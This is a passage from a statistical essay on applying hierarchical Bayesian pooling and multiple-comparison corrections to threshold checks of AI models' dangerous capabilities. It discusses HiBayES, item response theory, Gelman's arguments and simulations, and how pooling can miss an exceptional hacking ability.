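- *Tasks in a domain.* The model's success rates on related sets of tasks inform each other. This is the easiest case to defend if the tasks require similar skills.
- *Domains within a model.* Results in biology inform estimates of hacking ability. This relies on the correlations across domains for which there is little evidence.
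- *Models on a benchmark.* Earlier models' scores inform the estimate for a new one. This would drag a much stronger model down towards its predecessors unless the analysis also allows for its general ability.

### Separating ability from difficulty

The invented example pools distances from thresholds, which is convenient but hard to justify. The thresholds reflect judgements about danger, and a developer could set them strictly in one domain and leniently in another. Suppose the developer raises all three AI research thresholds by 3 standard errors. This changes no score or ability, so it should not affect the estimate for a cyber benchmark. The group mean falls to −2.0, but the distances become far more spread out, so τ² rises to 4.7 and the weight to 0.83. As a result, the estimate for the first cyber benchmark rises from 0.2 to 1.3, and the probability of a crossing rises from 0.62 to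 0.92.

Pooling raw accuracies is no better, because they depend on the benchmark's difficulty as well as the model's ability. A better model separates the two, as item response theory does for single questions. It uses the *log-odds* of success, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. For model m on benchmark k,

$$\text{logit}(p_{mk}) = g_m - d_k + \delta_{mk}, \qquad \delta_{mk} \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

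Here g is the model's general ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and δ is the model's particular strength or weakness on that benchmark. Partial pooling now applies to δ, so a score shrinks towards the value expected from g and d.

We need earlier models' scores to separate a benchmark's difficulty from a new model's own strengths and weaknesses. Suppose earlier models averaged 80% on benchmark A and 20% on benchmark B, or about 1.4 and −1.4 in log-odds. If the scale sets their average general ability at zero, the difficulties are −1.4 and 1.4. A new model that scores 90% on A and 50% on B is ahead of its predecessors by 0.8 on A and 1.4 on B. B is therefore its better result despite the lower accuracy, and the numbers to pool are 0.8 and 1.4.

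The threshold enters only at the end. Suppose the new model's general ability predicts a score of 70% on a cyber benchmark, the threshold is 80%, and the model solves 85 of 100 tasks. The score is 0.89 above the prediction in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.28. If earlier models typically departed from their predictions by τ = 0.3, the weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.078) = 0.53. The estimate is then 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.89 = 1.32, or 79%. The observed score is 5 points above the threshold, but the probability that the ability is above it is only 0.38. (This treats the prediction as exact, which it wouldn't be.)

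Scores from earlier models also help estimate the spread, τ. Nine scores from one model give 8 independent comparisons, while nine scores from each of thirty models give 29 × 8 = 232. If the estimate were still 0.82, as in the invented example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.63 to 1.01 instead of from 0 to 2.3. The probability for the first cyber benchmark would then lie between 0.40 and 0.77, which is still a wide range. Related versions of the same models would provide less information than thirty unrelated models.

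In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a simpler model of this kind, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They applied the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula has no δ, so a model's particular strengths remain in the gap between its actual and predicted scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. These developer-specific patterns violate the assumption that deviations are unrelated draws from one distribution.

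Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. If the estimated difficulty d is too high, the prediction for a new model is too low, and partial pooling pulls a good score down too far. This could cause misses in threshold checks. The problem is especially likely with a benchmark for a dangerous capability that no earlier model had.

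The single τ in all these models makes every benchmark equally informative about every other, after adjusting for difficulty. A full covariance matrix can relax this. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, used one to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from a fraction of its questions. They group questions that earlier models answered in the same way, and use the earlier models' average score as the prior mean for each group. Groups with similar earlier results get a higher prior covariance. The posterior mean is

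$$\mu + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \Delta)^{-1}(s - \mu)$$

where s contains the new model's scores on the groups, Σ is the prior covariance matrix, and Δ contains the sampling variances. With one group, this is the shrinkage formula, with Σ in the place of τ² and Δ in the place of σ². The same formula applied to benchmarks could let one hacking test inform another more than it informs a virology test. The analyst would need a believable Σ, and for dangerous capabilities there is little published data to estimate it from.

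### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built a general tool for this kind of analysis, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe. They also argue that it makes multiplicity corrections unnecessary. Their simplest example estimates the ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two domains, coding and reasoning. Instead of assuming normal errors, it models the number of correct answers directly:

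$$\text{correct}_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \text{logit}(p_j) \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \tau \sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.1)$$

The model answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 0.47 on coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 on reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). A simple average over all answers would be about 0.78, because most questions test reasoning. HiBayES instead puts overall performance halfway between the two domains.

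For a score of 0.47 on 1,257 questions, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.50, almost the same as the interval Luettgau and colleagues report. With this much data, pooling hardly changes the estimates or the uncertainty for each domain. Luettgau and colleagues point out that their intervals are much wider than the standard errors of the raw scores, and warn that the standard errors could make evaluators overconfident, but a 95% interval normally extends about two standard errors on each side.

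With little data, the prior would matter a great deal. A half-normal prior with scale 0.1 puts 95% of its probability on a τ below 0.2, which corresponds to about 5 percentage points near an accuracy of 50%. The actual domains are 37 points apart, and eight thousand answers are enough to outweigh the prior. If Claude had answered only 20 coding questions and got 9 right, the same priors would put its coding ability at almost 0.8, because under the model most of the gap between coding and reasoning would be luck.

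The same applies to the invented example. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and an ability of 0.80, the standard error is 0.25 in log-odds, so the HiBayES prior has a scale of 0.4 standard errors. With this prior, the nine scores give a probability of 0.17 that the AI model has crossed the first cyber threshold, compared with 0.57 under the uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to check what their priors imply before fitting, and they present this statistical model as an illustration. Anyone who copies its settings for a threshold check on a few expensive tasks would assume in advance that the AI model has no exceptional abilities.

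The second example nests four benchmarks within the two domains and the domains within two AI models. Again the data are plentiful and the results are close to those of ordinary tests. Each level has one spread, so the statistical model doesn't estimate whether some pairs of domains are more closely related than others. UK AISI's summary of the work, *HiBayES*, lists estimating correlations across tasks and domains as a possible extension.

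A third example shows that the lower level of the statistical model must also be chosen carefully. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, the AI models tended to solve a task on every attempt or on none. A binomial model assumes one success rate for all tasks of the same kind, so Luettgau and colleagues replaced it with a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own rate and fitted the data better. In a threshold check, treating ten attempts at one task as ten separate tasks would make the standard error too small, so partial pooling would shrink the score too little.

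### Pooling questions and adding axes

NIST applied *generalised linear mixed models*, a family that includes the binomial models above, to results from 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. This method pools across questions within a benchmark and, like item response theory, estimates question difficulty and AI model ability together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals for accuracy on similar new questions. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

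Chemistry questions had especially high estimated difficulty for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. An evaluator who based priors for difficulty on human judgements could therefore be badly wrong.

NIST also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, so that task needs more questions. It varied more from attempt to attempt on the fallacy task, which could gain more from repeated attempts. Adding questions or attempts would increase the weight that partial pooling gives to the model's own score.

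Modelling several general abilities instead of one can also make pooling more realistic. In 2026, a Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index replaced its single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one scale. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge fell on the science scale, alongside GPQA and very hard maths. This is some reason to pool them with other science tests, but it is not evidence about practical laboratory skill.

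The scores alone are too sparse to determine four axes. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program settled on different sets of axes. The developers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. All the runs then agreed on the axes, but four out of ten still placed some groups of humans and older AI models differently on the agentic axis. No frontier model had taken the tests that define the question-answering axis. A hierarchical model produces an estimate and an interval even for an ability nobody has measured, but the frontier estimates on this axis come from the priors.

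### What more tasks cannot fix

In the basic shrinkage formula, running more tasks reduces σ until the score gets nearly all the weight. This assumes that σ contains only errors that more tasks would average out. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested that assumption on 29,923 attempts by 54 models at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, using 13 scaffolds. They measured the reliability of a ranking of the models, which has the same form as the shrinkage weight, with the variance of true differences between models in the place of τ² and the variance of errors in the place of σ². For one benchmark, the error variance is

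$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model} \times \text{task}}}{n_{\text{tasks}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model} \times \text{scaffold}}}{n_{\text{scaffolds}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_{\text{tasks}}\, n_{\text{scaffolds}}}$$

Adding tasks reduces the first and last terms. The middle term reflects how well each scaffold suits each model, and it falls only if the evaluator uses more scaffolds. Reliability for ranking the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the benchmarks, and unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests website use, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

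The same limit applies to shrinkage. Suppose the match between model and scaffold adds a variance of 0.5 to each score in the invented example. With unlimited tasks and one scaffold, the correct weight on the score would be 0.67/(0.67 + 0.5) = 0.57. An analyst who counted only sampling error would give the score a weight of 1 and treat the scaffold's peculiarities as the model's ability.

Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The pooled estimates also matched rankings on four benchmarks outside the analysis more closely than simple averages did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. However, three of those four comparisons had only six or seven models.

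These figures concern general ability across many kinds of agentic task, so a model's special strength on one benchmark counts as error. In a threshold check, though, that strength is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Eight other benchmarks can improve the prediction g − d for a hacking test, but they can't directly measure δ, the part that would make a model exceptional at hacking.

Threshold checks also need accurate scores, and Hardy and colleagues found scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A scaffold that lowers all models' scores equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can move a model below a threshold.

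## The argument that shrinkage makes corrections unnecessary

In the invented example, partial pooling lowers the estimate for the first cyber benchmark from 2.0 standard errors above its threshold to 0.2, and the probability of a crossing from 0.98 to 0.62. An evaluator who requires a probability of 0.95 would not declare a crossing, and neither would one who used Bonferroni's rule. Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model already does what a multiplicity correction is meant to do, so researchers who fit one can usually drop the correction.

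### The argument in five steps

Gelman and colleagues wrote for researchers in education and social policy, who compare schools, states and treatments. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Exact null effects are rarely believable. No two schools are equally good to the last decimal place, so there is little point in guarding against the mistake of rejecting exact equality.
2. The errors that matter are errors of sign and size. A *Type S error* claims the wrong sign, for example that a harmful treatment helps. A *Type M error* gets the magnitude badly wrong.
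3. Researchers should model related quantities together. Eight sites that run the same programme are evidence about each other, and eight separate tests ignore that evidence.
4. Partial pooling makes comparisons more cautious, and most cautious where noise dominates.
5. Therefore a hierarchical analysis needs no further correction.

The fourth premise is a piece of algebra. The *z-score* of a comparison is the estimated difference divided by its standard deviation. Pooling multiplies the difference between two scores by the shrinkage weight w, but it multiplies the standard deviation only by √w. The z-score therefore becomes

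$$\frac{X_j - X_k}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}}$$

The second factor is always below 1. It is 0.89 when the true spread τ is twice the standard error, 0.71 when they are equal, and 0.45 when τ is half the standard error. In the invented example, pooling reduces the z-score for the difference between the highest and lowest of the nine scores from 3.1 to 2.0. Pooling moves the estimates by an amount that depends on how noisy they are, whereas a classical correction leaves them unchanged and widens the intervals by an amount that depends on the number of tests.

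Greenland and Robins made part of this argument in 1991. They argued that multiple comparisons are an "opportunity to improve our estimates" by using information about the whole set, and Gelman and colleagues quote them at length.

Luettgau and colleagues apply this conclusion to AI. In a table that compares HiBayES with conventional tests, the entry for multiple comparisons reads: "No adjustment of estimates needed, all parameters are estimated simultaneously using a single GLM" (generalised linear model). This reason isn't quite right, because the protection comes from the distribution that the abilities share, not from estimating them simultaneously. If an analyst estimates nine abilities simultaneously in a single model with a separate flat prior for each, the results will match nine uncorrected checks.

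Luettgau and colleagues also use a stricter standard than it may appear when they compare two AI models, counting a difference only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap. If the intervals are independent and equally wide, the difference must exceed 2.77 of its own standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. A two-sided Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons would set the same cut-off.

### What the simulations found

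Gelman and colleagues tested their argument with a simulation based on the eight schools in the coaching experiment. The estimated effects ran from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18, and there was no evidence that the schools really differed. They drew eight true effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, added noise matching the original standard errors, and compared all 28 pairs of schools. They ran this simulation 1,000 times, then repeated it with a standard deviation of 10 for the true effects.

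They compared pooling only with uncorrected tests. The Bonferroni rows below come from applying the cut-off for 28 comparisons, 3.12 standard errors, to the same set-up.

| True spread | Method | Comparisons that were significant | Share of those with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | Hierarchical | 0.5% | 89% |
| 5 | Bonferroni (calculated) | 0.4% | 90% |
| 10 | Uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
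| 10 | Hierarchical | 3% | 96% |
| 10 | Bonferroni (calculated) | 1.6% | 99% |

With the smaller spread, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of the uncorrected analyses and in 5% of the hierarchical ones.

The 63% and 86% look too low. With a spread of 5 and these standard errors, a significant difference has about a 75% chance of having the right sign even for the noisiest pair of schools. The average over all pairs is about 81%, rising to about 93% with a spread of 10. Uncorrected tests are still the least reliable of the three, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

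Pooling clearly acts as a correction here. When the true differences are small, it has almost the same effect as Bonferroni's rule. It has an advantage with the larger spread, where it makes nearly twice as many claims as Bonferroni's rule, though a slightly higher share of them are wrong.

The hierarchical intervals were also less reliable than their 95% level implies. When a 95% interval excludes zero, the chance of a wrong sign should be at most 2.5%, but in the simulations it was 11% with the smaller spread and 4% with the larger. This is probably because the model has to estimate the spread from eight results. When the schools happen to look very different in a run, the model overestimates the spread, pools too little, and makes several claims at once. The figures fit this explanation, since the model made claims about 0.5% of all comparisons and those claims occurred in 5% of the runs,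 which is about three claims in each of those runs.

The case for pooling is stronger when real differences are large. Gelman and colleagues compared the average maths scores of fourth-grade pupils in 2007 for every pair of US states. A hierarchical model produced confident claims about more pairs than the standard correction, which controls the false discovery rate. Pooling had little effect because the states differ a lot compared with the noise, while the standard correction became stricter only because there were many pairs.

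But some of that gain came from a looser threshold. Gelman and colleagues claimed that one state was ahead of another if at least 950 of 1,000 posterior draws put it ahead, which requires a posterior mean difference of about 1.645 posterior standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a raw difference of 1.96 standard errors. If the standard deviation of the true state averages were four times the standard error of each state's average, a raw difference of 1.70 standard errors would satisfy the Bayesian rule, making it more permissive than an uncorrected two-sided test.

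### Exact nulls and near misses

The first premise fits threshold checks better than it fits many of the problems it was written for. An evaluator checks whether an ability is above or below a threshold, and no one has to believe that it equals the threshold exactly. A false alarm is then a Type S error, because the evaluator has claimed that the ability is above the threshold when it is below. If the posterior probability of a crossing is 0.62, declaring one has a 38% chance of being a Type S error.

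Giving up exact nulls does not remove the multiplicity problem, though. If all nine abilities are a tenth of a standard error below their thresholds, nine uncorrected checks still produce at least one false alarm 31% of the time, compared with 37% when every ability equals its threshold. Expecting a lower risk requires believing that few abilities are that close to their thresholds. That belief concerns the spread of abilities and needs its own evidence.

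Gelman and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, in which the true differences are nearly zero instead of exactly zero. They answer that the state scores are clearly inconsistent with that possibility too. This is a good answer for the states, but it doesn't apply to a set of benchmarks on which a new model may be close to several thresholds.

Gelman and colleagues also accept that corrections can be reasonable when effects are tiny. Their example is a study which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters: 52% of their children were girls, against 44% for everyone else. They counted 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made with the same survey. Either a correction or a Bayesian analysis would have prevented the mistaken claim. The p-value of 0.015 is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons. Real differences in sex ratios are usually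 under one percentage point, and a Bayesian analysis with a realistic prior gave a probability of only 58% that the effect was positive.

### Shrinkage towards or away from a threshold

The algebra behind the fourth premise applies to the difference between two members of a group. It doesn't cover the difference between a score and a fixed threshold outside the group, because pooling moves the score towards the group's centre, which may be towards the threshold or away from it.

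Measure everything from the threshold again, and suppose the evaluator knows the centre μ and the spread τ. The probability of a crossing reaches 0.95 when the score is at least

$$1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}} \;-\; \mu\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

With σ = 1, this gives the following cut-offs:

| Centre of the group | Cut-off if τ = 0.82 | Cut-off if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error below the threshold | 4.1 | 2.1 |
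| At the threshold | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| One standard error above the threshold | 1.1 | 1.6 |

An uncorrected check uses a cutoff of 1.645 in every case, and Bonferroni's rule for nine checks uses 2.54. Partial pooling is about as strict as Bonferroni if the centre is at the threshold and the spread is 0.82. It is more lenient than an uncorrected check if the other abilities are mostly above their thresholds, and an ability exactly at its threshold would then set off a false alarm 14% of the time.

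In the invented example the centre is −1.0, so going by the table, the first cyber benchmark would need a score of 4.1. But a score that high would also raise the estimated centre and spread. Re-estimating both at each possible score lowers the required score to about 2.8.

In the programme for premature babies, pooling was more lenient than the corrections. Uncorrected tests found a significant benefit at seven of the eight sites, a false-discovery-rate procedure at six, and Bonferroni's rule at five. When Gelman and colleagues also divided the children by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the hierarchical intervals came near it. The programme seems to have worked almost everywhere, so pooling moved weak results away from zero. This is sensible if the sites are alike. It also means that pooling isn't a correction in the ordinary sense, because a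 correction can only make significance harder to reach.

If an AI model has crossed most of its thresholds, pooling would make the developer quicker to assume that it has crossed the rest. Many developers would accept that, but the hierarchical model can't be relied on to limit false alarms in such a case.

### Disparate domains

Gelman and colleagues qualify the third premise. They write that multilevel models suited their examples because all the estimates concerned the same phenomenon, which made it reasonable to treat them as exchangeable. A suitable model takes more effort to build when the outcomes come from "several disparate domains".

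Their own example with several outcomes is fairly simple. It has eight cognitive tests given at eight sites, for 64 treatment effects. The model lets the effects depend on the child's age and on whether a test is verbal, so that the remaining differences between effects are closer to exchangeable. For a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, they say they would not treat the 120 combinations as one exchangeable group. They expect hierarchical models to eventually replace corrections even there, but they don't supply a model for that case.

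Cybersecurity, biology and AI research differ from one another at least this much. In the invented example, the probability for the first cyber benchmark ranged from 0.51 to 0.88 depending only on the choice of group.

Gelman and colleagues reply that classical corrections also assume exchangeability, because they treat all comparisons alike. Bonferroni's rule divides the error level equally among the tests, but its guarantee holds even if the tests have nothing in common. A developer who groups hacking and virology benchmarks together may lose power under Bonferroni, but may get the wrong posterior from a hierarchical model.

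### Calibrated on average

The argument that no correction is needed relies on a property called *calibration*. If the abilities of a very large number of AI models really are draws from the analyst's prior, then among the models that produce a particular set of nine scores, the share that have crossed the first cyber threshold equals the posterior probability. So if an evaluator declares crossings only at probabilities of 0.95 or more, at least 95% of the declarations will be right in the long run, however many checks there are. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) describes the same property in clinical trials with adaptive designs and contrasts it with the difficulties these designs create for Type I error.

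Gelman (2016) states the condition in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*: "Bayesian methods are calibrated if you average over the prior." The post demonstrates this with a million simulated effects, using a prior with the same spread as the true effects. In the table, "claims" are results whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Spread of true effects, in standard errors | Method | Results that led to a claim | Wrong sign | Average size claimed | Average true size |
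|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Classical | 7.4% | 13.9% | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | Bayesian | 62 in a million | 3.2% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Classical | 15.8% | 3.9% | 2.64 | 1.34 |
| 1 | Bayesian | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1.68 | 1.69 |

The Bayesian estimates have almost no Type M error, even though only the most striking results became claims. (The 3.2% is two wrong signs out of 62.) But half of the true effects in the first simulation were positive, and the Bayesian analysis identified almost none of them. A social scientist can leave such cases undecided, but a developer has to release the AI model with or without safeguards.

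Bayesian calibration gives a weaker guarantee than the Bonferroni correction. Bonferroni limits the chance of a false alarm whatever an AI model's true abilities are, while Bayesian calibration holds on average over abilities drawn from the prior. For a particular model with one exceptional ability, the error rate can be much higher.

The Bayesian standard also applies to claims one at a time. If nine claims are independent and each has a posterior probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one is wrong is 37%. An analyst who needs all nine to be right can calculate the probability of that from the joint posterior, but the nine separate probabilities don't show it directly. In this respect the Bayesian standard is closer to the false discovery rate than to the family-wise error rate.

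A flat prior on each ability offers no protection at all, because the probability of a crossing is then simply one minus the p-value. (A flat prior on the spread τ is a different thing and doesn't prevent pooling.)

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, measured how large the problem was in a simulation of 100,000 effects, most of them very small, each observed with a standard error of 1. A false-discovery-rate procedure selected the 932 most extreme results.

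- Flat-prior 95% intervals covered the truth for 95.1% of all the effects, but for only 65.4% of the 932 selected ones.
- With the prior that had actually generated the effects, the intervals covered 95.3% of the selected ones.
- A frequentist correction for selection covered 95.4%. It did so by widening the intervals from about 2 standard errors on each side to 3.5.

The correct prior therefore gives more informative intervals than the correction does, with the same coverage. An analyst with the wrong prior would have done better to use the correction.

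### The selection paradox

In classical statistics, singling out the highest of nine scores after seeing the data changes the inference. A. P. Dawid pointed out in 1994 that this isn't so in Bayesian statistics, because a posterior is "already fully conditioned on the data". It is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity beforehand or picked it because it looked extreme.

Many people find this hard to accept, and Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains why. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs, drawing their true effects from a known normal distribution with variance 1 and adding measurement noise with variance 4. The best estimate of a drug's true effect is then a fifth of its measured effect. A drug measured at 3 has an expected true effect of 0.6, whether the experimenter picked it at random or because it had the highest measurement of the ten.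 The other nine drugs are irrelevant because the prior already describes the population they came from.

The result changes if the analyst doesn't know the centre of the group. Senn lets the drugs share a class average, which is itself uncertain, and keeps the prior for any single drug exactly as before. Suppose the noise variance is 0.5, the top drug measures 3, and four others average 1. The estimate for the top drug depends on how the prior variance divides:

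- If drugs in the class are identical, it is 1.3.
- If half of the variance lies within the class, it is 2.0, the same as when the drugs are unrelated.
- If three quarters of it does, the estimate is 2.1.

The other drugs now matter, but only through their measurements. It still makes no difference that the analyst picked the highest. Senn finds the dependence on the prior disturbing because data on one drug could never reveal how the variance divides, yet the division becomes crucial once there is a second drug. In a later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) presents the hierarchical prior as a partial way to restore the frequentist intuition, without saying that either school is right.

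For threshold checks, this means an evaluator may single out the first cyber benchmark after seeing the scores, as long as all nine scores go into the model. Gelman gives much the same advice in *Analyze all your comparisons*, where he writes that "the original sin is selection" and recommends modeling every comparison of interest instead of picking out a few and adjusting their p-values.

Yekutieli replies to Dawid that it matters *how* selection happens. In his example, students' true ability and the error in their observed scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and a college admits students with scores above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the ordinary Bayesian answer. Now suppose a teacher has one fixed student whose score varies, and makes a prediction only when the score is above zero. Weak students rarely get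 such scores, but here every student eventually does, so the prediction for a score of 1 falls to 0.10. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), the posterior needs no adjustment if the parameter and the data are redrawn together until selection occurs, but it does if the parameter stays fixed while the data are redrawn. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the conventional view and considers an alternative posterior for selected data.

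Rerunning a benchmark doesn't change an AI model's ability. If a developer repeats a test until the score is reassuringly low and reports only the last run, the ordinary posterior will be wrong, and pooling with eight other benchmarks won't correct it. The remedy is to include every run, because Dawid's argument holds when the analyst conditions on all the data, including the discarded runs.

### Which tests belong together

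Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, think the Bayesian view also solves an old problem with corrections, that nobody can say which tests to count. They discuss a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's deaths from heart disease. The study tested eight combinations of grandparent and grandchild, and one was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. A critic applied a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, because the researchers had also run 16 secondary analyses. Sjölander and Vansteelandt object that, by that logic, anyone could make a main result non-significant by running enough secondary tests.

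AI developers have the same difficulty deciding how many tests to correct for, since Bonferroni's formula requires that number but provides no way to choose it. A hacking test could count as one of three cyber checks, one of nine checks on the model, or one of hundreds run on successive versions during the year.

On the Bayesian view, one test is relevant to another only if their hypotheses or data are related. A biology score should affect an estimate of hacking ability only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated. Sjölander and Vansteelandt draw a provocative conclusion from this. If researchers test 20 unrelated and dubious causes of cancer on separate data, and only milk has a probability above one half of being a cause, they can report milk and ignore the other 19.

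This argument holds only if the prior is sound, because the protection against fishing for results comes entirely from the low starting probability. Suppose each dubious cause starts with a 1% probability of being real. The data must then be 99 times as likely if the cause is real as if it isn't before that probability reaches one half, which will rarely happen by chance. If each cause starts at 50%, any evidence in its favor pushes the probability above one half, and that will probably happen by chance for several of the 20.

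Sjölander and Vansteelandt don't recommend a formal Bayesian analysis in most cases, because experts can seldom quantify how closely two hypotheses are related and a complete analysis would have to include every related test anyone has run. They also show that correlated errors can make a strong result on one test count against another, as in the two-benchmark calculation earlier. They suggest reporting ordinary p-values for all the tests and weighing them informally. In the Swedish study, the reader would ask how plausible it is that an effect exists for one combination of relatives but none of the other seven. An evaluator could ask the same about a model that passes one cyber check and fails eight others.

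### When pooling is strong enough

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test of this claim in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* They simulated 100 data sets for each of 2,016 scenarios typical of ecology. Each data set had 5, 10 or 20 groups, and they varied the amount of data, the spread between groups, and how evenly the data were divided among the groups. They also made some pairs of groups exactly equal, so any difference found within those pairs was a false alarm.

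The hierarchical model never had a higher family-wise error rate than a model without pooling, and it often had a much lower one. But the hierarchical model's rate still exceeded 5% in about 73% of the scenarios. Ogle and colleagues conclude that hierarchical models do not always avoid the multiple comparisons problem.

The shrinkage factor explains this. When groups differ a lot or the data are plentiful, the model pools very little, so each equal pair effectively gets an ordinary uncorrected test. The data sets with 20 groups contained eight equal pairs, and eight independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 34% of the time.

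To measure the strength of pooling, Ogle and colleagues compare how many parameters the data effectively have to estimate under no pooling, partial pooling and complete pooling. Their index is

$$\text{PPI} = \frac{p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{partial}}}{p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{complete}}}$$

which is 0 without pooling and 1 with complete pooling. The family-wise error rate fell to 5% at an index of between 0.50 and 0.65. Larger groups and unevenly divided data needed the stronger pooling. As a rough guide, Ogle and colleagues suggest that no correction is necessary above 0.65, at least for up to 20 groups. Stronger pooling also meant more misses. In four real data sets the index ranged from 0.11 to 0.61, so none reached the guideline. The one with 4,704 comparisons had a high family-wise error rate, while the one with only seven comparisons had no false alarms.

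In the simple normal model, this index is roughly one minus the weight on the score. The invented example has a weight of 0.40, so its index is about 0.60, just short of the guideline. However, the guideline comes from comparing groups with each other, and a threshold check also depends on which side of the threshold the group's centre is on.

Gelman and colleagues could fairly object that Ogle's false alarms all come from exact ties between group means, which they don't believe occur and which a normal distribution of those means rules out. For threshold checks, the equivalent of a tie is an ability exactly at its threshold. Running more tasks weakens the pooling, but it also puts an ability slightly below its threshold more standard errors below it, so fewer abilities are close enough to cause false alarms. An evaluator who wants the 5% guarantee to hold even for the abilities that are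 still that close needs a correction.

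## When one capability is exceptional

Ogle and colleagues counted false alarms, but partial pooling can also cause misses. If a model is much better at hacking than at anything else, pooling treats most of the difference as luck, and the evaluator may overlook the one ability that needs a safeguard.

### A miss and a false alarm

Suppose a model's true ability on one hacking benchmark is 1.5 standard errors above the threshold. The evaluator expects its abilities to vary around a centre of −1 with a spread of τ = 0.5, as they did in earlier models. The score then has a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the evaluator declares a crossing whenever one is more likely than not, the posterior mean has to be positive:

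$$-1 + 0.2\,(X + 1) > 0$$

This requires a score above 4, so sampling error would have to add at least 2.5 standard errors to the true ability.

| Rule | Score needed | Chance of detecting the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected check at the 5% level | 1.645 | 44% |
| Bonferroni for nine checks | 2.54 | 15% |
| Pooled, probability of a crossing above 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| Pooled, probability of a crossing at least 0.95 | 7.7 | Less than one in a billion |

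"More likely than not" is a lenient standard. With a flat prior and no pooling, it would flag every positive score and detect this ability 93% of the time.

The evaluator assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution, and this one is five standard deviations above the mean. An ability that high should occur less than once in three million draws. If the assumptions are right, such misses are too rare to matter, and the pooled analysis is calibrated on average. But a standard deviation estimated from earlier models may not apply to a model that its developer trained differently.

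The 0.6% also depends on fixing the spread in advance. If the evaluator instead estimates the centre and spread from the model's own nine scores, using the same subtraction as in the invented example, an exceptional score raises the estimated spread, which weakens the pooling. With typical scores on the other eight benchmarks, the score needed for detection falls from 4 to about 1.2, and the chance of detection rises to 62%. Adding data from earlier models makes the estimated spread more precise, but it removes this protection for the first model that breaks the pattern.

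The opposite error occurs when the centre is above the threshold. If τ stays at 0.5 and the centre moves to +1, as for a model that has crossed most of its thresholds, the posterior probability of a crossing reaches 0.95 at a score of −0.32, which is below the threshold. An ability at its threshold would then set off a false alarm 63% of the time, compared with 5% for an uncorrected check. An ability one standard error below its threshold would do so 25% of the time.

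### Lower total error, larger individual errors

Shrinkage remains attractive because it makes the estimates more accurate as a group. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved a result that many of his colleagues found hard to believe. When someone measures three or more quantities with normal errors, the raw measurements are not the best estimates if the aim is to minimise the total squared error. Stein and Willard James later published a formula that does better:

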